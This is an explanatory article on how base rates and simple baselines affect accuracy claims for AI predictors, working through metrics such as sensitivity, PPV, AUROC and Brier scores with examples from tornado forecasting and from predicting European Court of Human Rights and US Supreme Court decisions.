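# Base Rates and Simple Baselines Behind Accuracy Claims for AI Predictors

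## What an accuracy figure leaves out

An AI predictor is a program that takes the known facts of a case and forecasts its outcome, such as whether a court will rule for the applicant or whether a patient will get worse overnight. Most predictors learn from past cases whose outcomes are on record. Their makers tend to summarize performance in one number, *accuracy*, which is the share of all predictions that are correct. Accuracy depends on the cases as well as on the program. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, and when it is very low or very high, even a program that ignores the facts of each case can be highly accurate. If an outcome occurs in 2 cases out of 100, a program that predicts "no" every time is right 98% of the time.

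In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, without "any study of the meteorological record". According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), tornadoes struck on only 51 of 2,803 occasions, and Finley was right in 28 of the 100 cases where he predicted one. Gilbert thought the fallacy was treating forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of no tornadoes as equally difficult.

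Finley's forecasts could still have been useful. When Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred 28% of the time, compared with 1.8% across all the forecasts, so the warnings identified conditions about fifteen times as dangerous as usual. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, but it would never have warned anyone.

### One model, a thousand cases

In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 cases. The outcome occurs in 100 of them, the positive cases, so the base rate is 10%. The model flags 60 cases as positive, and 35 of those flags are correct. By subtraction, the other 25 flags are wrong, and the model misses 65 positive cases and correctly leaves 875 negative cases unflagged.

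| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 65 | 875 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (35 + 875) / 1,000, or 91.0%. Nearly all of it comes from the 875 negatives that the model did not flag. Two other measures assess real positives and real negatives separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of real positives that the model flags, here 35/100 = 35%, so the model misses about two in three. *Specificity* is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 875/900 = 97.2%.

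*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs, here 35/60 = 58%. People often confuse it with sensitivity, because both have the 35 correct flags as the numerator and differ only in the denominator. Equating the two ignores base rates. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, noticed their colleagues making this mistake. Meehl and Rosen complained that base rates "are virtually never reported" in the literature on psychological tests, so a reader could not tell whether a test led to more correct decisions than past frequencies alone would have.

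The accuracy figure itself is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with the base rate as the weight. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it as

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

The invented model's accuracy is 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 97.2% = 91.0%. At a base rate of 10%, performance on negatives counts nine times as much as performance on positives, and at 1% it counts 99 times as much. Real systems can also do well on negatives and poorly on positives. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI that reads medical scans, describes a test with 18 questions about disease for each CT scan. One model got 96.45% of the negative answers right and 30.38% of the positive ones. Its overall accuracy would still look good because most of the answers are negative.

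### Baselines, and the share of error removed

A *baseline* is a score to compare with the model's score. The simplest is the *majority-class baseline*, the score of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. In the example, always predicting "no" scores 90.0%, one percentage point below the model's 91.0%.

One point can be a lot or a little, depending on how much room the baseline leaves. The *share of error removed* puts the gain on that scale:

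share of error removed = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

The share of error removed here is (0.910 − 0.900) / 0.100, or 10%. "Always no" makes 100 errors, one for each positive. Each correct flag removes an error and each wrong flag adds one, so the model's 35 correct and 25 wrong flags remove a net 10 errors. So when positives are the minority, flagging improves accuracy only if more than half the flags are right. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado flags were right, so they added a net 44 errors to the 51 made by always predicting "no tornado". The share of error removed was about −86%.

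The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. A coin toss is right half the time at any base rate, so a maker could truthfully present the invented model as 41 points better than a coin. A guesser who flags 10% of the cases at random would be right 82% of the time. Both are weak baselines when "always no" scores 90%. Weather forecasters met the same problem and call the gain over a reference forecast *skill*. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, warns that random chance is usually not the best reference and suggests the long-term average or persistence, which means forecasting no change from the latest observation.

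Two tougher baselines use some knowledge of the cases. A *simple-rule baseline* is the score of a rule using one to three obvious facts, such as a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. A *status quo baseline* is the performance of the people or tool already making the decision. Suppose, in the example, that a rule using one obvious fact flags 50 cases, 29 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 90.8%, and the model removes only 2% of its error. If experienced staff flag 80 cases, 46 of them correctly, their accuracy is 91.2%, and the share of error the model removes is −2%. The model's maker could still report a 10% improvement over the easier baseline, even though the model does slightly worse than the staff.

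The share's denominator is based on a perfect score, but many human outcomes may not be predictable anywhere near perfectly. A small share can therefore mean that the model is weak or that nobody could predict the outcome much better.

### The same model at other base rates

Sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases and specificity only from negative cases, so neither changes with the mix of cases, provided each kind stays as hard to classify as before. Accuracy and PPV do change with the mix. Here is the invented model at three base rates, with sensitivity fixed at 35% and specificity at 97.2%.

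| Base rate | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Share of error removed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 99.0% | −240% | 11% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 66.1% | 50.0% | 32% | 93% |

The model does the most harm relative to doing nothing in the row with the highest accuracy. Baygin and colleagues built a starker case, with 100 positives among 10,000. A screening model that found 80 of the 100 was 94.9% accurate, while a rule that labeled every case negative was 99.0% accurate. They also held sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% while lowering the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, and the share of positive predictions that were correct (PPV) dropped from 88.9% to 0.8%.

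The bottom row shows expected accuracy on a *balanced test set*, which has equal numbers of each outcome regardless of how often each occurs in reality. This accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or 66% for this model. Researchers like balanced sets because "always no" scores only 50% on them. A reader who sees "66%" in a research paper and "91%" in a brochure might not realize that both figures describe the same model.

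Here the balanced figure is the lower one, but balanced accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. Another invented model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. On a balanced set it scores 77.5%, comfortably above the 50% baseline. At a real base rate of 10% it scores 75.5%, well below the 90% of "always no", and about three in four of its flags are wrong. The model may still be useful, but the balanced figure doesn't show how many of its flags are false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, raises this objection to balanced accuracy in general. Even a small false-positive rate, multiplied by many healthy patients, can produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle. In the top row of the table there are about eight false alarms for every correct flag.

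### Scores behind the flags

Most predictors produce a score or probability for each case, and someone chooses the cut-off that determines which cases are flagged. Two common measures evaluate the scores without a cut-off.

The first is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If the invented model produced only flags, its AUROC would be 0.66, the same as its expected accuracy on a balanced set. Now suppose its scores also sort the 940 unflagged cases into a middle group of 340, containing 45 of the missed positives, and a bottom group of 600, containing the other 20. The flags do not change and accuracy stays at 91.0%, but the AUROC rises to 0.77. Neither the AUROC nor the table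 of flags can be calculated from the other alone.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models but less useful to anyone who has to act on a flag. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, calculates that with an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct if the base rate is 50%, 25% if it is 10%, and 10% if it is 3%.

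AUROC also doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Baygin and colleagues took one set of 5,000 cases and stretched or squeezed the predicted probabilities without changing their order. The AUROC was 0.825 each time, though only one version's probabilities matched how often the outcome occurred. The *Brier score*, which does reflect the difference, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. It was 0.157 for the version that matched and 0.168 and 0.170 for the distorted ones.

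Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that a weather forecaster could not improve by putting down something other than an honest estimate. Statisticians now call such a measure "proper". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this one of its two tests for 32 measures in medical use. The popular F1 score, a blend of PPV and sensitivity, is the only one of the 32 to fail both. Brier also showed that a forecaster with no skill at all does best by quoting the base rate every time. In Brier's example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so those figures are double what today's formula gives.)

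The base rate is therefore the natural baseline for probabilities too. The *Brier skill score* is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline's. If the invented model gives 60% to each flagged case and 7% to each of the rest, its Brier score is 0.075. Giving every case the 10% base rate scores 0.090, so the model's Brier skill score is 17%. The raw Brier score, like raw accuracy, depends on the base rate. Giving every case the base rate scores 0.25 when that rate is 50% and 0.01 when it is 1%, although neither forecast shows any skill.

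Even a skill score is hard to compare between a rare outcome and a common one. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025) say researchers have little guidance on this, and in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* they propose using a bet as a common scale. They convert each set of predictions into a weighted coin that is as uncertain as the predictions, then calculate how much a bettor who knows the better coin would expect to win from an opponent who sets the odds by the baseline coin. In predicting who survived the *Titanic*, knowing passengers' sex and ticket class is worth about 35 cents per dollar bet against an opponent who knows only the overall survival rate. By the same calculation, the invented model is worth about 2 cents.

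### The cases behind the number

All of these measures depend on the test cases, and a correctly calculated figure can still come from the wrong ones. The usual safeguard for forecasts is a *temporal holdout*, a test set containing only cases later than every case used to build the model. It guards against one form of *leakage*, which is information reaching the model that would not exist when someone needs the prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

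They also use "leakage" to cover test sets that differ from the population in the claim. For instance, a study of autism prediction left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They count 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Leakage can account for all of a new method's apparent advantage over older ones. Of the 12 papers on predicting civil war that they could check, four claimed that complex machine learning beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and those were the only four with leakage. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three, and in the fourth the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

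Base rates differ widely across courts, prisons, hospitals and employers, so 80% accuracy may be impressive in one setting and worse than always guessing the most common outcome in another. To judge a claim in any of these settings, a reader needs to know what the makers claimed and on which measure, what a rule with no learning would have scored on the same cases, how well the people already doing the job perform, and whether the test cases resemble those the predictor is used on.

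## Predicting violations at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty whose articles protect rights such as life, liberty and a fair trial. The court publishes its judgments online in a fairly uniform layout, and in each one it rules "violation" or "no violation" on the articles at issue. Researchers therefore have thousands of texts with known outcomes. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found at least 27 papers that try to predict the court's decisions.

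Most judgments find a violation. The share was 81.55% in the 14,910 cases used in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023). One reason is that the court dismisses weak complaints before judgment. About 90% of applications are inadmissible, according to *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), so the court never rules on their merits. The base rate therefore depends on whether a predictor is for judgments or for all applications. Always guessing "violation" is usually right for judgments but wrong for about nine in ten applications.

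### Early results on balanced sets

Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues published the first widely noticed result in 2016. They used a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word or phrase and adds up the weights to make a prediction. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on how much verdicts depend on the judge, reports that they reached 79% accuracy on 584 cases, half of them violations. The cases concerned Articles 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 6 (fair trial) and 8 (private and family life).

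Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on such a set, 29 points below the model's 79%. In the larger collection from *European Court of Human Rights Open Data project* (Quemy, 2018), violations made up 87% of the rulings on those three articles. A model that was right on 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations would be 79% accurate there, eight points below a rule that always predicts a violation.

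Even the 79% was too high, because the input still contained passages of the court's arguments that referred to the outcome, as Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. Some of these researchers, at the University of Groningen, had already removed those passages and extended the method to nine articles. Their accuracy averaged 75%, again on balanced sets.

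The Groningen group then trained the program on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, for the three articles with the most cases. Average accuracy ranged from 58% to 68% when the training judgments ended in 2013, or in one run in 2005, compared with 77% for the same articles when the years were randomly mixed. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew, though the program also had far fewer cases to learn from in the run with the longest gap. With the years mixed, a version given only the judges' surnames averaged 65% across the nine articles.

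### Testing on the court's real proportions

O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) believed that *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* was the first study of this court to use a realistic test set. They started from 9,703 judgments and built a separate model for each of 12 articles. The models received text from the procedure and facts sections but not the legal reasoning or the verdict. For each article, software tried 15 learning algorithms and kept the one that did best on the training data.

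The training sets were balanced, so the Article 6 model learned from 504 violations and 504 non-violations. The test sets kept the ratio of past judgments, which for Article 6 meant 539 violations and 56 non-violations. The baseline was a rule that always predicts the most common past outcome for that article. For Article 6, this rule is correct in 539 of the 595 test cases, or about 91%.

| Article | Violations in test set | Non-violations in test set | Accuracy of the constant rule |
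|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (effective remedy) | 138 | 11 | 92.6% |
| 6 (fair trial) | 539 | 56 | 90.6% |
| 5 (liberty) | 168 | 18 | 90.3% |
| 2 (life) | 58 | 8 | 87.9% |
| 3 (torture) | 175 | 27 | 86.6% |
| 10 (expression) | 45 | 14 | 76.3% |
| 8 (private life) | 93 | 30 | 75.6% |
| Five others | 44 | 32 | 60.5% |
| All 12 | 1,260 | 196 | 86.7% |

Overall, the models got 68.83% of the rulings right and the rule got 86.68%, a gap of 17.85 percentage points. The paper describes the rule's score as 29.7% higher, but its own two figures give a relative difference of 25.9%. The rule made 194 errors on 1,456 rulings and the models made about 454, so the models' share of error removed relative to the rule was −134%. The rule did better on nine of the 12 articles. The other three, Articles 7, 14 and 18, accounted for only 52 of the test rulings.

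Balanced training explains much of the loss. A model trained on equal numbers of each outcome starts by treating them as equally likely, so it predicts "no violation" whenever the evidence in the text favors that outcome even slightly. Under Article 6, however, violations outnumber non-violations by 9.6 to 1, so that prediction is more likely to be right than wrong only if the evidence favors it by more than 9.6 to 1. If the evidence favors it by 4 to 1, the balanced model puts the probability of no violation at 80%, but the real probability is 29%.

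Researchers have a reason to balance their data, since a model trained on the raw proportions may learn only to answer "violation" every time. They can train on balanced data and then correct the probabilities for the real base rate, which means requiring stronger evidence for "no violation". If its probabilities are accurate, the corrected model should do at least as well as always answering "violation", although it may do so by giving that answer in nearly every case. The 68.83% is the accuracy a user would get from the models' uncorrected predictions, so it doesn't prove that the texts are uninformative.

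### Could the models still set priorities?

O'Sullivan and Beel accepted that the court was unlikely to use their models to decide cases, but argued that the models could help with the backlog by identifying likely violations for the court to hear first. They said the constant rule could not do this because it makes the same prediction for every complaint under an article.

A tool can be less accurate than a simple baseline and still sort cases well, as Finley's tornado warnings did. For a rough estimate of how well these models would sort, suppose they were right on 68.83% of violations and the same share of non-violations. They would then flag 928 of the 1,456 rulings as violations, and 867 of those flags (93%) would be correct. A random choice of 928 rulings would contain 803 violations, so hearing the flagged cases first would bring forward 64 more violations than a random choice would.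 It would also put 393 actual violations behind the flagged cases. The AUROC of this two-way sort would be 0.69.

But base rates can sort cases too. Complaints under Article 13 succeeded 93% of the time and complaints under Article 8 only 76% of the time, so a clerk could rank cases by article without reading them. That ranking has an AUROC of 0.65 when applied to the test counts for all 12 articles. On this estimate, a list of 12 success rates gives most of the models' improvement over a random order. The court also already orders its cases by importance and urgency, and O'Sullivan and Beel did not compare the models with that policy.

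### Finished judgments and pending cases

Quemy reported a much higher figure for the same court, an average accuracy of 96.45% across 11 articles, weighted by the number of cases. The unweighted average is 94.43%. The base rate of violations ranged from 64% for Article 34, which governs who can apply to the court, to 93% for Article 1. Always predicting a violation would have been right for 87.8% of the rulings. Quemy's best models cut that baseline's error rate by about 71%, while O'Sullivan and Beel's models more than doubled it.

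The most likely reason for the difference is that Quemy removed only the conclusion from each judgment, so the models could use the court's legal reasoning, where the judges explain what they are deciding and why. For each article, Quemy also reported the best result from 13 algorithms and three kinds of input. Choosing the best by its score on the same cases inflates the result slightly.

Dropping the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because the court also writes the facts section. Medvedeva and McBride explain that facts emerge during litigation. Each side answers the other's account, witnesses may change theirs, and the judges then record the facts that matter for the legal rules they apply. A lawyer advising a client before the judgment does not have that text. The Groningen group had earlier argued that the facts section was a fair substitute, since the basic facts are on record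 years before the ruling.

Medvedeva and colleagues tested this. They distinguish *classifying* a judgment, using text written once the outcome was known, from *forecasting* it, using documents that existed before the decision. For forecasting they used "communicated cases", which are summaries that the court sends to the accused government, often years before the judgment. Each contains the applicant's version of events and questions for the government. The researchers matched each summary to its eventual outcome, then trained three kinds of model on either the judgments or the summaries, always testing on a later year than the training data. Only the training sets were balanced. Each column of the table gives the result for the best of the three models.

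| Year of judgment | Always "violation" | Classifying from the judgment's facts | Forecasting from the communicated case | Share of error removed by forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59.5% | 87% | 68% | 21% |
| 2019 | 57.6% | 92% | 67% | 22% |
| 2020 | 67.2% | 62% | 65% | −7% |

Violations are less common here than in the earlier studies, partly because the researchers counted complaints as non-violations when the court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits. In 2018 and 2019 the best classifiers looked very strong, while forecasts for the same cases were only eight to ten points better than the constant rule. In 2020 both did worse than the constant rule. The classifiers' sharp drop that year is odd, and the researchers looked for a cause but didn't find one.

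They also checked whether the classifiers did better on judgments simply because judgments contain more text. Cutting the facts sections down to the length of the communicated cases made little difference to the support vector machine's scores. They took this as a sign that the ruling affects how the court presents the facts. Some of the gap could instead arise because a communicated case contains only the applicant's side, whereas the judgment also covers the state's. Either way, the extra information in the judgment does not exist when someone needs a forecast.

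The support vector machine was the most accurate forecaster, or tied for most accurate, in all three years. It could beat the constant rule of always predicting a violation only if more than half of its "no violation" predictions were right. In 2018 and 2019, 62% were right, but in 2020 only 47% were. It correctly identified only 51% to 55% of the claims that failed, compared with 72% to 77% of those that succeeded.

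### Benchmarks that do not forecast

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to 2023 that claim to predict court decisions anywhere in the world. Only 12, about 7%, used data available before the judgment, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more may have qualified, but their data was private. The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the other papers reported more than 90%. Only one of the text-based forecasts passed 70% accuracy, a study of communicated cases at the European Court of Human Rights that reached 75%. The later experiments in the table above scored lower, between 65% and 68%.

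The standard benchmarks take their facts from finished judgments. One of the most prominent, LexGLUE, contains 11,000 cases from this court. According to *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), its training cases date from 2001 to 2016 and its test cases from 2017 to 2019. The test cases are therefore later than the training cases, but they still use text that the court wrote for the judgment. Medvedeva and McBride conclude that such benchmarks are of little or no help for predicting future judgments. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) still uses such data, predicting Article 6 outcomes from facts documented after the ruling. It also points out that the 17-judge Grand Chamber can overturn the seven-judge Chambers that decide most cases, so some of the "correct" answers in a test set are provisional.

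The measure can also mislead. In 2019 Ilias Chalkidis and two colleagues introduced neural networks that predicted whether the court had found any violation, with a best score of 82%. *The Judge Variable* calls that figure accuracy, while Steging and colleagues call it an F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity. Steging and colleagues calculate that always answering "violation" would score an F1 of 89.83% on their own 14,910 cases, and they describe this as beating the state of the art. That comparison is too harsh because, according to Medvedeva and colleagues, the 82% is a macro F-score, which takes both outcomes into account. On the 2019 test set, where 66% of the cases were violations, always answering "violation" would score about 40% if the F1 scores for the two outcomes were averaged. The neural networks did beat that rule, but they used text from finished judgments.

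Steging and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives any constant rule a score of 0, because a system can be accurate by almost always predicting the more common outcome. One of their own systems predicted a violation in 99.5% of its test cases and was 91.2% accurate, because about 91% of those cases were violations.

### People and language models

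The models predict the decisions of the court's judges, so the judges' accuracy cannot serve as a status quo baseline. The natural comparison is with people who read the same text. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, paid 41 final-year students to read the facts sections of Article 6 judgments from 2015 onward and guess the outcome. They were right 51.1% of the time. Violations made up 60.0% of the cases they read, so always guessing "violation" would have scored about nine points higher.

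Legal training made no clear difference. Law students who had studied the Convention or worked on a project about its cases scored 48.3%, other law students 53.2% and computer science students 49.1%. Halfway through, the researchers showed everyone eight practice cases with the real verdicts, but accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% before to 51.1% after. The participants were all students, so the results are weak evidence of how well lawyers with experience before the court could do. The Groningen program had scored 81% on a balanced set of Article 6 cases, but it had learned from hundreds of labeled judgments.

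Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent Article 10 cases, which concern freedom of expression, and asked for a legal assessment and a prediction. With no special training and a basic prompt, the model scored 82% on 22 cases. A prompt with a legal expert's step-by-step method and one built from the court's own guide to the article each scored 77%, the same as always answering "violation". The basic prompt got one more case right than that baseline.

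The setup also made the task easier for the model. The facts came from the finished judgments, and the researchers supplied a list of the precedents the court had cited in its assessment. Roughly half of the cases may have fallen within the model's training period. Three law students compared the model's assessments with the court's own and rated most of them fairly highly, with averages between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5 for completeness. But the ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was right. The researchers noted a bias toward predicting a violation, which barely lowers accuracy when 17 of the 22 cases are violations.

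In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) took on a harder task: predicting how much money the court will award for suffering and other non-financial harm in cases that applicants win. Their 14,575 judgments include some with an award of zero. They trained on judgments up to July 2019 and tested on 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026. The equivalent of the majority-class baseline here is to always guess the median past award, which was off by €11,006 on average. The best model, a set of decision trees using a table of case features, was off by €9,881, an improvement of 10.2%. The best prompted language model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, was off by about €10,800. Larger models, and agents that could look up earlier cases, did not reliably do better.

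A few very large awards dominate those averages. The trees improved more on the typical case, cutting the median error by 28%, from €3,200 to €2,315. They also put awards in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.53, whereas a constant guess cannot rank cases. Every kind of model did poorly at identifying awards of zero. Always guessing zero had an F1 score of 0.495, compared with 0.190 for the trees and 0.530 for a method that copied the awards of similar past cases.

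## Predicting the US Supreme Court against a rule that always says "reverse"

The US Supreme Court's nine justices vote either to affirm a lower court's ruling, which leaves it standing, or to reverse it, and they usually reverse. In the term that began in October 2020, the court reversed 55 of the 69 rulings it reviewed, or 79.7%, and its average reversal rate since 2007 was 70.7%, according to Ballotpedia (2021), an online encyclopedia of American politics. Always predicting "reverse" would have been right about 71% of the time over those years.

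The court reverses so often because it chooses its cases. It receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and fully reviews about one in a hundred. Even among petitioners who pay the filing fee, only 4.1% get a hearing, according to Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the docket. The justices have little reason to hear a case they think was decided correctly. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) also describes an earlier filter. Under a 1984 theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, the two sides settle most lopsided disputes, so the ones that reach judgment are close to 50–50. The justices then choose from these, which raises the share of reversals.

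As at the European Court of Human Rights, the base rate is very different if every petition is counted. The Supreme Court refuses nearly all petitions, which leaves the lower ruling in place, so a rule that always predicts the ruling will stand is almost always right.

Knowing which lower court a case came from doesn't help much either. The Supreme Court reversed 44 of the 59 federal appeals court rulings listed in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025). It reversed eight of the 13 appeals courts more often than it affirmed them, and it reversed and affirmed the other five equally often. A forecaster who knew only these totals in advance still could not have beaten "always reverse".

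### Two centuries of votes

Stiglitz describes an early contest between experts and a program. For the 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues asked 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields before oral argument, when the justices question each side's lawyer. The experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time, and a vote among the experts on each case was right 66% of the time. The program used six facts about each case, such as the type of each party and the court of origin, and was right 75% of the time. The program's score is four points above the average for "always reverse" since 2007, and both expert scores are well below that average.

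*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a method meant to work for any term in the court's history. It uses a random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their answers. The model used coded facts about each case and trained on earlier terms before predicting the next one, so every test was a temporal holdout. From 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes.

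The study's baselines, called null models, predict from past outcomes alone. "Always reverse" is a poor baseline for such a long period, because the court had to hear most of the appeals that reached it until Congress widened its discretion in 1891 and 1925. Over the last century of the data, the random forest beat the strongest null model by nearly 5%. Katz and his coauthors had tuned that null model on the same cases they scored it on, an advantage no real forecaster would have. If the 5% means percentage points and the random forest was about 70% accurate in that century too, it made roughly one-seventh fewer errors than the null model.

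The paper says that the model uses only data available before the decision, and all of it does exist the day before the ruling. But Stiglitz points out that the inputs include when the court decided the case, which a lawyer advising a client just after oral argument would not know. That timing may hint at the outcome, because a divided court can take longer to decide.

A third group, Aaron Kaufman and two colleagues, reported predicting 74% of cases correctly for 2005 to 2015. They split cases randomly into training and test sets, so their model could learn from other cases in the same term as those it was tested on. Stiglitz warns that this may have inflated the result, since cases in one term share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices.

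### The 2024 term

Stiglitz, who teaches at Cornell University, compared several predictors on the term that ran from October 2024 to mid-2025. The data covers 56 cases, of which the court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. (Truscott and Feldman have more reversals partly because they count one case three times.)

For his own model, Stiglitz used language models to turn the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument into a structured summary, which included the legal stakes and how often each justice questioned each side. He then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms to predict how a given justice would vote. He simulated each case 10,000 times using the nine predicted probabilities, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and used the share of simulations that ended in reversal as the probability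 of reversal. The model used no press commentary and no information from after the argument.

The human predictions came from FantasySCOTUS, an online league that the law professor Josh Blackman founded in 2009. Players predict each justice's vote, and the site combines their predictions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports that the crowd correctly predicted 76.36% of 55 cases, down from 83.05% the term before.

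| Predictor, 2024 term | Votes correct | Share of error removed, votes | Cases correct | Share of error removed, cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Ruger program, rerun | 68% | 9% | 72% | −4% |
| Katz model, rerun | 68% | 9% | 75% | 7% |
| Katz model, inputs limited to time of argument | 68% | 9% | 73% | 0% |
| Stiglitz model | 74% | 26% | 82% | 33% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 46% | 76% | 11% |

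The older programs barely improve on the constant rule. The Katz model's two-point lead is about one case, and it disappears without the inputs that nobody has at the time of argument. The model's 75% accuracy on this term exceeds its historical 70.2% only because the court reversed so often.

The Stiglitz model did much better. His precision and recall figures imply that it predicted "reverse" in 47 of the 56 cases and was right in 39. It predicted "affirm" in the other nine and was right in seven, so it got five more cases right than the constant rule. It still missed eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to the court's usual outcome, reversal, when the signal from a case is weak.

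### A nine-point lead on 56 cases

The model predicted 46 cases correctly (82%), against 41 (73%) for "always reverse". Only the nine cases where their predictions differed help show whether that lead is luck, since the two made the same prediction in the other 47. The model was right in seven of the nine and the rule in two. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur 18% of the time.

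A confidence interval gives the same answer in percentage points. The lead is (7 − 2) / 56, or 8.9 points, with a standard error of √(9 − 5²/56) / 56, or 5.2 points. Taking 1.96 standard errors on each side gives a 95% interval from −1.3 to +19.2 points, so the model could be slightly worse than the rule or much better. The model's own accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 90%.

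If the model is right in seven of every nine disagreements with the rule, a test would need about 150 cases, or nearly three terms, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The interval also covers only chance variation in which cases came up in 2024. It leaves out changes between terms, such as a new justice, which Stiglitz names as the largest risk to future performance. He has been posting live predictions for the 2025 term, which should roughly double the evidence.

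The lead over the crowd is even less certain. Stiglitz breaks down the results for 54 cases by how the justices divided, and on these the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. The two scored the same on unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 rulings, and the difference came from one case decided 8–1 and one decided 7–2.

The crowd had an advantage because players could read the news and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to commit after oral argument. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, before the term opened, but if the language models that wrote the summaries were newer, their training data might have included some outcomes, which would have given the model an advantage too.

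### What the model adds, and when

Most of the model's gain depends on oral argument. When Stiglitz trained a second version without the oral argument transcripts, accuracy fell from 82% to 71% on cases and from 74% to 70% on votes. The second version got 40 cases right, one fewer than "always reverse". Someone deciding whether to settle before the hearing would have done about as well with that rule.

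A much simpler rule, also based on oral argument, predicts that the side asked more questions will lose. Shortly after he joined the court, Chief Justice John Roberts studied 28 cases and found that this side lost 86% of the time. That is higher than the accuracy of any model in the table, but the sample is very small and Roberts didn't compare the result with a constant rule. His 86% also isn't directly comparable with figures from the 2024 term, when reversal rates and the format of argument were different. Testing the rule on the same 56 cases would be worthwhile.

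Stiglitz uses his model's accuracy in each area of law as a measure of how predictable that area is. The model scored lowest in criminal procedure, with 60% of ten cases correct, and he suggests that discretion may matter more there. But his figures imply that the court reversed in six of those ten cases, so always predicting "reverse" would also score 60%. In economic cases the model predicted reversal all 16 times and scored 75%, which is the reversal rate. In cases about judicial power it got 11 of 12 right, when always predicting "reverse" would have got nine. A low score in one area can therefore reflect a lower reversal rate rather than less predictable law, and there are too few cases in each area to tell which.

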